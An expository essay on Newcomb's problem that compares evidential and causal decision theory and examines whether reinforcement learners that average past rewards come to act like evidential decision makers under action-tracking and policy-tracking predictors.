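# Does Learning from Past Action-Outcome Frequencies Make an Agent an Evidential Decision Maker?

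## Newcomb's problem, two decision theories and learning from a record

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcomes of its options are uncertain. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and taking the action with the largest total. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a puzzle about which probabilities belong in that calculation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the action. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would bring about, and holds fixed the probabilities of everything the action cannot affect. The two theories agree about most everyday decisions but disagree about Newcomb's problem,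 which philosophers have debated for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

That argument concerns what a rational agent ought to do. One can also ask what an agent would end up doing if it had no theory and simply repeated whichever action had worked best. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, argued that this habit, often called the "law of effect", results in EDT, and he considered the point trivial to prove. Such an agent should then learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld later co-wrote a paper on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the problem in which agents that keep trying both options cannot settle on taking one box. The two results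 do not contradict each other, but reconciling them requires being careful about what the predictor knows and what the agent records.

### Two boxes and two calculations

An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this but not what the predictor forecast. The problem has included a record of past trials since Nozick (1969) presented it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He asked readers to suppose that the predictor had often been right about their own past choices, and about the choices of many similar people in this same situation.

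| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists express this by saying that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

EDT ignores the columns taken separately and asks how likely each column is once the agent has taken a given action. For an action A and possible states S₁, S₂ and so on, the evidential expected utility is

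EUₑ(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ),

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of the state given the action and U is the value of the outcome. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that value is proportional to money. Then:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore favours taking one box by a wide margin. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does the same calculation for a predictor that is right 95% of the time. The gap is then larger, with an expected value of 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both.

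Causal theorists object to the conditional probabilities in this formula, because such probabilities measure evidence, and evidence is not the same as influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, a second head becomes more likely in the eyes of an observer, although the first toss does nothing to the second. CDT removes this kind of evidence from the calculation. In the form that the philosopher David Lewis gave it in 1981, the formula is

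EU꜀(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ),

where each Kᵢ is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses, one for a full opaque box and one for an empty one. The important change is that P(Kᵢ) does not depend on A. If p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, the two options come out as follows:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
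- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

A causal decision theorist who is 90% sure the opaque box is full expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $901,000 from two-boxing. If the agent is instead 90% sure the box is empty, the amounts are $100,000 and $101,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability p that the box is full, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

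EDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy, but it favors one-boxing even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Let x be the probability that the forecast is right. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × x, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × (1 − x) + $1,000 × x = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × x. One-boxing is worth more when $2,000,000 × x exceeds $1,001,000, or when x is above 0.5005. At 50.05%, both options are worth $500,500. The threshold is this low because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the prize in the transparent one.

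Assuming that the predictor is equally accurate about both choices is convenient but unnecessary. Without that assumption, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000) higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. This form of the condition is more useful for learning agents because it refers only to how often the box is full after each choice.

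Much of the case for one-boxing appeals to past results. Almost everyone who took one box left with a million, and most of those who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers accept these figures but deny that they give anyone a reason to leave $1,000 behind. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the figures to the fact that people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, though flying business class does not make anyone rich. On this view, the successful one-boxers got a million because their opaque box was already full. The textbook also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and who would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. The two sides therefore agree on the statistics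 but disagree about whether a correlation should guide a choice when the choice does not cause the correlated outcome. An agent that has only the statistics cannot take part in that disagreement, which is why its behaviour is worth working out.

### An agent that keeps averages

A frequency learner is an agent that records the average outcome that followed each action and favours the action with the best average. It needs no model of the predictor or the boxes. For each action it stores one number, Q, and a count of how often it has taken that action. After the nth trial of the action, with reward Rₙ, it replaces the old average by

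Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ + (1/n) × (Rₙ − Qₙ).

This is the sample-average method from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The term in brackets is the error, which is the latest reward minus the average so far, and the agent moves its estimate by 1/n of that error. Suppose an agent has taken one box three times and found $1,000,000, $1,000,000 and nothing. After two trials, its average for one-boxing is $1,000,000. The error on the third trial is −$1,000,000, so the agent lowers the average by a third of $1,000,000, to about $667,000. The average for two-boxing does not change, because the agent updates only the average for the action it took.

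A common variant replaces 1/n with a constant step, say 0.1. Kang, in lecture slides for Seoul National University, recommends it when the chances of reward change over time, because it gives recent rewards more weight than old ones. With a step of 0.1, the empty box in the example would have lowered the estimate from $1,000,000 to $900,000, however many trials had come before. The choice of step becomes important only when conditions change, as they do when the predictor reacts to an agent that is still changing its habits.

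Bell and colleagues use a more general rule, Q-learning, which adds the estimated value of the agent's next situation. That term is zero in a problem where nothing follows a single decision. In some of their experiments, the Q-values are the historical mean rewards.

The averages alone do not determine what the agent does, because it also needs a rule for turning them into a choice. If it always took the action with the best average, an unlucky first trial could put it off an action for good. Two rules that avoid this are in wide use:

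- An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the best average with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. With two actions and ε = 0.05, it takes the better-looking one 95% of the time.
- A softmax agent gives every action some probability, and gives more to actions with higher averages. The probability of action a is exp(Q(a)/β) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The number β, the temperature, sets how strongly the averages count.

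Suppose a softmax agent has averaged $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both. At a temperature of $400,000 it takes one box about 88% of the time, and at $100,000 more than 99.9% of the time. Designers usually shrink ε or the temperature towards zero as the record grows, so that the agent experiments freely at first and later relies on what it has found.

### Policies and realised actions

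Both rules give each action a probability, and the agent then draws its action at random using those probabilities. The probabilities are the agent's policy, and the action it takes on a given trial is the realised action. A policy is mixed if it gives more than one action a positive probability.

An agent could toss a fair coin before every choice, taking one box on heads and both on tails. Its policy is the same on every trial, with a probability of one half for each action, but the action it takes depends on the coin. Someone who has read the agent's instructions knows the policy completely but still cannot tell which action it will take on a given trial. To predict that, they would also need to foresee how the coin will land.

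A "reliable predictor" may track the agent's action or only its policy. An action-tracking predictor's forecasts correlate with the realised action even when the policy stays the same. With the coin-tossing agent, such a predictor fills the opaque box more often on days when the coin comes up heads. A policy-tracking predictor knows the probability of each action but nothing more about which one the agent will draw. It may fill the box on half of all days to match the policy, but the box is as likely to be full on tails days as on heads days.

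Bell and colleagues note that in most philosophical versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. They consider a policy-tracking predictor more realistic for computer programs, because someone with the source code can work out a program's probabilities but cannot in practice predict its pseudo-random draws. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states that the usual theory of reinforcement learning takes the environment to be fixed independently of the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues' setting breaks this assumption because the predictor reads the policy and fills the boxes accordingly.

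### What "being an evidential decision maker" could mean

The claim that a frequency learner is an evidential decision maker has at least three readings, and they differ in strength.

On the weakest reading, the claim is only about behaviour: the learner ends up taking the actions that EDT would select. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, distinguishes which decision theory people want an artificial agent to follow from which theory describes how a given design behaves. Only the second question is at issue here. An agent can match EDT's choices without estimating anything. For example, a machine with the single instruction "take one box" does so in Newcomb's problem.

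On a more demanding reading, the learner estimates the same quantity that EDT maximises. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this quantity as E(U | A = a), the expected utility among agents who take action a. CDT instead maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the action to a. An average over past trials of an action looks like a direct estimate of E(U | A = a). Sjölander adds that an EDT agent acts on its own subjective model of E(U | A = a), which may be wrong. A frequency learner therefore matches a particular EDT agent only if that agent's probabilities agree with the frequencies in the record.

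An agent can estimate the quantity without basing its choice on it. Oesterheld points out that causal theorists accept that, once an agent has acted, the conditional expectation is the best estimate of what it has gained. A two-boxer who has asked for both boxes should believe that she will probably receive only $1,000, but she denies that this estimate should have decided her choice.

On the strongest reading of the question, the learner accepts EDT as a principle. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, an online primer, presents EDT as a theory of how agents ought to decide and traces it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985, online 2022), frames the dispute as one about motives, asking whether people should act only for the sake of what they might bring about, or whether it is enough that an action is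 highly correlated with something desirable. A table of averages contains no answer to that question. A convinced causal theorist could build a frequency learner that repeatedly takes one box and still hold her own theory. The cases in the following sections therefore test whether the learner agrees with EDT in its verdicts and estimates, not whether it accepts the principle.

Let f₁ be the fraction of recorded one-boxing trials in which the opaque box was full, and f₂ the same fraction for two-boxing trials. The learner's average for one box is $1,000,000 × f₁, and its average for both boxes is $1,000,000 × f₂ + $1,000. One-boxing has the better average when f₁ − f₂ is greater than 0.001, which is EDT's condition with frequencies in place of probabilities. If f₁ and f₂ are equal, the average for both boxes is higher by the $1,000 from the transparent box, so the learner takes both, as an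 agent following CDT would.

The averages don't show why the box was full, so a learner would respond in the same way whether its choice filled the box, a predictor foresaw the choice, or some third factor caused both the choice and the full box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is that the inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not causally promote. A reader told about a gifted predictor may expect such a correlation, but the learner responds only to a correlation that appears in its own trials. The question for each case is therefore whether the record shows a correlation between the action and a state that the action does not cause.

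## A predictor that foresees the action itself

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces an action-tracking predictor that correctly predicts its actual choice 90% of the time. If the agent repeats whichever action has paid best, it will learn to take one box, as EDT recommends. This conclusion depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

### The law of effect as a rule for choosing

The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how animals learn to escape from puzzle boxes. Before the dispute over Newcomb's problem began, he proposed that a response becomes more likely to recur in a situation if satisfaction has followed it there. He called this the law of effect and meant it to describe behaviour. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, turns it into a rule for an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems. The agent should choose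 actions that were followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure.

The law of effect is appealing partly because it uses only outcomes that occurred. Decision theories are hard to test because an agent sees what it received after each trial but cannot go back and choose differently. For example, a causal theorist claims that a one-boxer would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Oesterheld considers the link to EDT worth proving, though the proof is simple, because people often find it surprising. The result also helps to predict how simple decision rules in artificial intelligence behave in Newcomb-like problems.

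### Why the averages approach EDT's figures

Let N(a) be the number of trials so far in which the agent took action a, and let N(a, s) be the number of those trials in which the state was s. In Newcomb's problem the state is either a full or an empty opaque box. A trial with action a and state s pays U(a, s), so the average reward after a is

Q(a) = Σ [N(a, s) / N(a)] × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states. The fraction in brackets is the relative frequency of s among the trials in which the agent took a. According to the law of large numbers, the relative frequency of an event over many independent repetitions approaches the event's probability. As N(a) grows, the fraction therefore approaches P(s | a), and the average approaches

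Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s),

which is the evidential expected utility of a. An agent that favours the action with the best average thus comes to favour the action that EDT selects.

The agent can identify the best action long before its averages are exact. If the best action's limit exceeds the next best's by d, the best action has the highest average whenever every average is less than d/2 from its limit. With probability 1, all the averages eventually stay that close. An agent whose exploration fades to zero therefore takes EDT's action on a share of trials that approaches 100%.

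Bell and colleagues describe the 2018 result more broadly, as applying to learners that assign values to whatever they choose, whether that is a single action or a whole policy. If the predictor foresees the action, assigning values to policies leads to the same choice as assigning them to actions.

The proof relies on four conditions. The first is that the trials are similar, meaning that the payoffs stay the same and the agent doesn't mix different problems in one tally. If half of its trials came from another game in which the opaque box is always empty, its average for one-boxing would approach $450,000, which is not the expected utility of one-boxing in either game.

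The relation between prediction and action must also stay the same when the agent's habits change, because learning changes those habits. A predictor with fixed accuracy meets this condition. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, whichever action the agent takes. It then fills the opaque box on 50% of days if the agent takes one box half the time, and on about 89% of days if the agent takes one box 99% of the time. In both cases, the box is full on 90% of the days when the agent takes one box and on 10% of the days when it takes both. A predictor that knows only the agent's probabilities does not keep these last two figures fixed.

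The agent must also keep trying every action indefinitely, because the law of large numbers guarantees nothing about an action tried once and then abandoned. Suppose an agent tries each option once and afterwards always picks the one with the better average. There is a 10% chance that the opaque box is empty on its single one-boxing trial. If it is empty, the average for one-boxing is zero, and the agent never one-boxes again because two-boxing always pays at least $1,000.

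Finally, one trial must not affect later ones. If the predictor always forecasts a repeat of the agent's previous choice, an agent that tosses a coin before each choice would find the opaque box full equally often after heads and tails, so its average for two-boxing would be about $1,000 higher. But after the first day, an agent that always took one box would get $1,000,000 each day, while one that always took both would get only $1,000. Taking one box causes the next day's box to be full, but the agent credits that money to the next day's action. Because of this effect, a causal theorist would also take one box as long as more trials lay ahead. Carry-over between trials therefore invalidates the proof and removes the disagreement between EDT and CDT that made the problem interesting.

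### A record at 90% accuracy

The invented record below meets all four conditions. The agent has taken each action the same number of times, and the predictor is right about each one 90% of the time.

| Trials of each action | Full boxes, one-boxing | Average for one box | Full boxes, two-boxing | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | $800,000 | 2 | $201,000 |
| 100 | 91 | $910,000 | 9 | $91,000 |
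| 1,000 | 897 | $897,000 | 104 | $105,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,004 | $900,400 | 993 | $100,300 |

The averages converge to $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the expected values EDT assigns with a 90% accurate predictor. For either action, a single reward has a standard deviation of $300,000. The typical error of the average is that amount divided by the square root of the number of trials, or about $95,000 after ten trials and $3,000 after ten thousand. Since the two expected values are $799,000 apart, the agent will usually rank them correctly after a handful of trials. If the learner uses a constant step of 0.1, its estimate for one-boxing keeps varying around $900,000, with a standard deviation of about $69,000, which is still small compared with the gap.

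Learning takes much longer when the predictor is weak. At 51% accuracy, one-boxing yields $510,000 on average and two-boxing $491,000, but a single reward has a standard deviation of about $500,000. After 100 trials of each action, about four agents in ten would still have a higher average reward from two-boxing. It would take roughly 5,500 trials of each action for the expected difference between the two averages to reach twice its standard error. EDT would recommend one-boxing to all of these agents from the start if they knew the predictor's accuracy. The proof concerns the long run, so an agent with a short record can disagree with EDT just through bad luck.

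### Newcomb's problem as an ordinary decision process

Bell and colleagues remark in a footnote that a regular Markov decision process can represent this version of the problem. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning. The chances of each reward and of each next situation depend only on the present situation and the action. Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor needs just one situation and two actions:

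- Taking one box pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1.
- Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 with probability 0.1 and $1,000 with probability 0.9.

This description leaves out the predictor. It would also fit two slot machines, and everyone, including a causal theorist, would rather play the machine that pays $900,000 on average. The usual convergence results for reinforcement learning apply unchanged.

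The description can leave out the predictor because the same frequencies of choices and rewards can arise whether the box is filled before or after the agent chooses. Suppose an agent chooses by tossing a fair coin on each of 1,000 days. On average, it takes only the opaque box on 500 days and finds it full on 450 of them, and it takes both boxes on the other 500 days and finds the opaque box full on 50 of them. Someone could produce these counts by watching the agent choose and then filling the opaque box with probability 0.9 if it took one box and 0.1 if it took both. A predictor could produce the same counts by filling the box in advance on half the days, provided that the agent then took one box on 90% of the days when the opaque box was full and 10% of the days when it was empty.

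The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers another way to see why EDT accepts the slot-machine description and CDT rejects it. Both theories can multiply utilities by plain, unconditional probabilities, as long as the states in the decision table are independent of the acts. EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, whereas CDT requires them to be causally independent. A full box is not probabilistically independent of the choice, so EDT needs different states, such as whether the forecast is right:

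| | Forecast right (0.9) | Forecast wrong (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In this table two-boxing no longer dominates, and the expected values are again $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. A causal theorist will object that the columns depend causally on the choice. If the predictor has forecast one-boxing, the agent makes the forecast right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. The causal theorist therefore insists on columns for a full and an empty box. A frequency learner doesn't use columns, but its averages converge to the expected values from the table that EDT allows.

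### Is the learner evidential or only blind to causal order?

One objection is that the learner's behaviour fits EDT no better than it fits CDT with a false belief about causes. An evidential decision theorist takes one box even though she knows that the predictor filled it before she chose. The learner has no information about which came first, so it takes one box for the same reason that it would play the better slot machine. A causal decision theorist who wrongly believed that her choice filled the box would also take one box. Calling the learner evidential therefore seems to credit it with a view it does not hold.

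The reply is that EDT also ignores causal order. Its formula contains only the probability of each state given the action and the value of each outcome. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) traces the calculation on a diagram of causes and effects. The decision carries information about the agent's decision rule, which carries information about the prediction and so about the agent's utility. Causal theorists call this a backdoor path, because it runs from the decision back to a common source and then forward to the outcome. EDT treats information from such a path the same way it treats the effects of the decision. An evidential theorist who learned that the boxes were slot machines with the same odds would not change her calculation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* criticizes both EDT and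 CDT for failing to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

The reply is good as far as the learner's estimates and choices are concerned. Describing the learner as a mistaken causal theorist is also less natural than it first appears, because the learner has no beliefs about causes.

The learner and an EDT agent still differ in how they use other information. Suppose a coin toss replaces the predictor and someone tells both agents. The EDT agent switches to two-boxing immediately, since the opaque box is now equally likely to be full after either choice. A learner with 10,000 old trials of each action would keep taking one box for many thousands more trials, because its averages change slowly and it has no way to use the announcement.

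The same issue arises in Transparent Newcomb, where the agent sees inside both boxes before choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that EDT then recommends taking both, because the decision gives no further information about contents the agent has already seen. A learner agrees only if it distinguishes the situations that an EDT agent would, which here means keeping separate averages for days when the $1,000,000 box is full and days when it is empty. It then compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 on full days and $0 with $1,000 on empty days, so it takes both boxes either way. If it kept one average per action and ignored what it saw, it could still favour one-boxing.

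The learner's agreement with EDT also depends on which outcomes it records. Suppose someone opened the boxes after every trial and the agent recorded a payoff for both actions, assuming that the contents would have been the same had it chosen differently. On a day with a full box, it would record $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. On a day with an empty box, it would record $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The average for two-boxing would then be exactly $1,000 higher however accurate the predictor was, so the agent would take both boxes, as CDT recommends. This agent also learns from experience, but its tally includes a causal assumption that the law of effect does not require. The original learner agrees with EDT because its particular tally ignores causal order.

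### Experiments with simple learners

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports simulations in which an underwater robot and a human in a small submarine face two leaks on the sea floor. Each can repair one leak or leave it. If the human repairs, the robot's payoff is −2,000 for repairing and −1,000 for not repairing. If the human does not repair, the robot's payoff is −4,000 for repairing and −3,000 for not repairing. Not repairing is better by 1,000 in either case, so it corresponds to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The human's choice takes the place of the predictor's forecast.

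One of Meyer and colleagues' learners kept average payoffs, much like the frequency learner. Another used SARSA, a common update rule that adds a discounted estimate of the next action's value to each payoff. In a repeated single choice, this extra term is the same on average for both actions, so it favours neither. Both learners were ε-greedy. Meyer and colleagues ran each for 10,000 steps, averaged the results over 50 runs and compared them with an agent that calculated expected utilities directly. They varied a probability p, which they called both a cooperation probability and a prediction accuracy.

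The SARSA learner never repaired when p was close to zero and always repaired when p was very high. Near p = 0.75, it chose more or less at random. The learner that kept averages followed the same pattern and behaved even more like the expected-utility agent.

The switch near 0.75 shows what the simulated forecast tracked, because the payoffs differ depending on whether p is a prediction accuracy or a cooperation probability. If p is the chance that the forecast matches the action the robot actually takes, a robot that does not repair usually meets a partner that does not repair either. If p is only the chance that the partner repairs, the partner's choice is unrelated to the robot's. The table gives the expected payoffs for both readings.

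| p | Repair (either reading) | No repair, forecast matches the action with probability p | No repair, partner repairs with probability p regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4,000 | −1,000 | −3,000 |
| 0.5 | −3,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| 0.75 | −2,500 | −2,500 | −1,500 |
| 1 | −2,000 | −3,000 | −1,000 |

Repairing is the better choice when p is above 0.75 only if the forecast matches the action the robot actually takes. If the partner chose independently, not repairing would be better by 1,000 at every value of p, and the learners would have had no reason to switch. The robot would also have no reason to repair if the partner knew only the robot's probabilities, because the partner's choice on any given day would have no further connection with the robot's. The predictor in these simulations was therefore action-tracking. Meyer and colleagues write that the learner cannot learn what to do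 near 0.75, but at that point the two actions are worth the same, so there is no better action to learn.

The threshold is higher than the 50.05% of the standard dollar version because the bonus is larger relative to the value of a favourable forecast. If a favourable forecast is worth L and the dominant action adds a bonus b, an EDT agent gives up the bonus when the predictor's accuracy exceeds (1 + b/L)/2. This is 50.05% when L = $1,000,000 and b = $1,000, and 75% when L = 2,000 and b = 1,000.

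Meyer and colleagues also let two learners play each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs were the same as the robot's, but each learner chose separately. When each received only its own payoff, both learned not to repair. When each received the sum of the two payoffs, both learned to repair, as expected, since repairing raises the sum by 1,000 whatever the other player does. With individual payoffs, the main change from the Newcomb runs was that no forecast linked the other side's move to the learner's own, and without that link the learners took the dominant action. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a recent experiment on a language model, found a similar drift towards defection when the opponent's moves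 were separate draws from the same model.

These simulations support the proof but add little independent evidence for it. Meyer and colleagues set the accuracy and held it fixed during each run, so the condition of a stable relation between forecast and action was guaranteed to hold. The results confirm that ordinary learning rules find the better average within 10,000 steps, but they do not show how often a real predictor would meet that condition.

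### When an overseer sets the reward

In all of these cases the reward is the payoff, but a designer may prefer to have an overseer score each action. Oesterheld's 2019 paper on approval-directed agency, meaning agents that try to maximise such a score, considers an overseer who calculates it as an expected utility after the agent has acted. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the score depends only on the money, and the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If the money is invested out of sight and the overseer sees only the action, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. Oesterheld assumes an agent that already has beliefs and follows EDT or CDT, and he doesn't discuss learning, but the same setup can be applied to a frequency learner. An evidential overseer who sees only the action awards $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing,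 so the learner takes one box. A causal overseer holds fixed the probability that the box is full and always awards $1,000 more for two-boxing, so the learner takes both, even though the predictor and the boxes are the same. But the causal overseer agrees that the evidential figures are the best estimates of what the agent has earned, so she must either report them and train an agent to take one box, or report figures she considers inaccurate in order to train one that takes both.

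## A predictor that knows only the probabilities

Agents learn to take one box when the predictor tracks their actions, because they find the opaque box full more often when they take it alone. A policy-tracking predictor removes that correlation. While the agent's policy stays the same, the opaque box is full equally often after either action, so taking both boxes earns more on average, by the amount in the transparent box. Yet the agent would earn the most with a policy of always taking one box.

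### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues model such situations with what they call a Newcomblike decision process. Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of each reward and each next situation may also depend on the policy. The model assigns rewards even to actions that the policy never takes, so it specifies what an agent that always takes one box would receive if it took both.

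The main example is a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. Suppose the car picks a style at random each day and other drivers do not know which one it picked. Careful days will presumably look better, because fewer accidents make up for longer journeys. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, other drivers may cut them off and refuse to give way. Comparing careful days with aggressive days does not reveal this effect, because a reputation for caution slows the car on both.

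In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with probability p, independently of the action that the agent then draws. The action value q_π(a) is the expected reward of action a while the agent follows policy π. The two action values are:

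- One box: 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p
- Both boxes: 15 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 + 10p

The agent takes one box with probability p and both with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
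| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more in every row, but the average reward rises with p. If the agent raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, it gives up the transparent box on an extra tenth of its trials, which lowers the average reward by 0.5. It also finds the opaque box full on an extra tenth of its trials, which raises the average reward by 1. The second effect is larger, but it raises both action values equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

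With the dollar payoffs, the action values are $1,000,000 × p for taking one box and $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 for taking both. An agent using CDT calculates the same two values if it assigns probability p to the box being full. The policy's average reward is $1,000 + $999,000 × p.

The predictor may often be right even though its forecasts are uncorrelated with the draws. If it forecasts one-boxing whenever it fills the box, its forecast matches the action with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.9, it is right on 82% of trials. But it is right on 90% of one-boxing trials and only 10% of two-boxing trials, because it fills the box 90% of the time in both cases. The overall success rate therefore does not show whether a predictor foresees the action.

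A predictor could achieve this by running a copy of the agent's program with fresh random numbers and filling the box if the copy takes one box. Bell and colleagues point out that anyone with the source code can always estimate the probabilities by sampling, even if nobody can work them out by reading the code. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) also models predictors as taking samples. In one example, the chance that the predictor forecasts an action is the fourth power of the action's probability, as if the predictor ran four simulations and forecast the action only if all four produced it.

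In Newcomb's problem, that rule would fill the opaque box with probability p⁴. Taking both boxes would still be worth 5 more, because the opaque box would be equally likely to be full after either action. The average reward would be 10p⁴ + 5(1 − p), which is 5 at p = 0, about 3.1 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 1. If an agent moved gradually from two-boxing to one-boxing, its average reward would therefore fall before it rose. Other rules for setting the probability of a full box from the policy would change the average reward in other ways, but the gap of 5 between the actions would remain.

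### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest action value under that policy. Always taking one box fails this test, since taking both would then be worth 15 and taking one only 10. Every mixed policy also fails, because it sometimes takes one box when taking both is worth 5 more. Always taking both boxes passes, since taking both is then worth 5 and taking one is worth nothing, so it is the only strongly ratifiable policy in this problem.

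The term comes from ratificationism, a view in decision theory that distinguishes a decision from the act it leads to. Roughly, it says that a decision is rational only if, given that the agent has made it, every act it can lead to has at least as much expected utility as any alternative. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiable decisions, but this does not affect the results about learning.

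A problem can have several strongly ratifiable policies, and the best policy can be one of them. Suppose two players each receive 2 if both choose action A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ, and the second player draws from the same policy as the first. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both strongly ratifiable. Choosing A a third of the time is also strongly ratifiable, because both actions then have an expected payoff of 2/3. Of these three policies, only always choosing A earns the maximum of 2. In games where the opponent follows the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

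Weak ratifiability requires only that the actions a policy actually takes have equal values, whatever the values of the other actions. Any policy that always takes the same action therefore satisfies it, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Some optimal policies fail even this weaker condition. In an example from Bell and colleagues, the first of two actions always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards fall by 100 × (p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action. The best policy has p = 0.505, so it regularly takes both actions even though their values are unequal.

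### Where a learner can settle

Their Theorem 2 connects strong ratifiability to learning for agents that keep an estimated value for each action and meet two conditions. First, the agent is greedy in the limit, meaning that as trials accumulate, it becomes almost certain to take an action whose estimate is at or very near the highest. Second, its estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges, the estimates approach the action values under the limiting policy. If such an agent's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every situation that the agent visits infinitely often.

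The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converged to one that took an action with positive probability even though some alternative was worth more. The estimates would approach the true action values, so the alternative's estimate would eventually become higher and stay higher. An agent that is greedy in the limit would then take the worse action with a probability that approaches zero, which contradicts the assumption.

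Suppose p settled at 0.9 in Newcomb's problem. The learner's averages would approach 9 for one box and 14 for both. From some trial onwards, taking both boxes would always have the better average, so p would fall towards zero instead of staying at 0.9. Nor can p settle at 1, because an agent that took one box on almost every trial, but never entirely stopped taking both, would average about 10 from one box and 15 from both. So p can settle only at 0, where the averages are 0 for one box and 5 for both. The learner then earns 5 per trial, half of what it would earn by always taking one box. With the dollar payoffs, it earns $1,000 per trial instead of $1,000,000.

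Only the second condition requires exploration. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two related update rules meet it when the agent tries every action infinitely often, uses a suitable step size, and faces an environment that changes continuously with the policy. A learner that keeps plain averages meets it if the policy settles down and the agent keeps trying both actions, because the later trials eventually outnumber any early trials made under a different policy.

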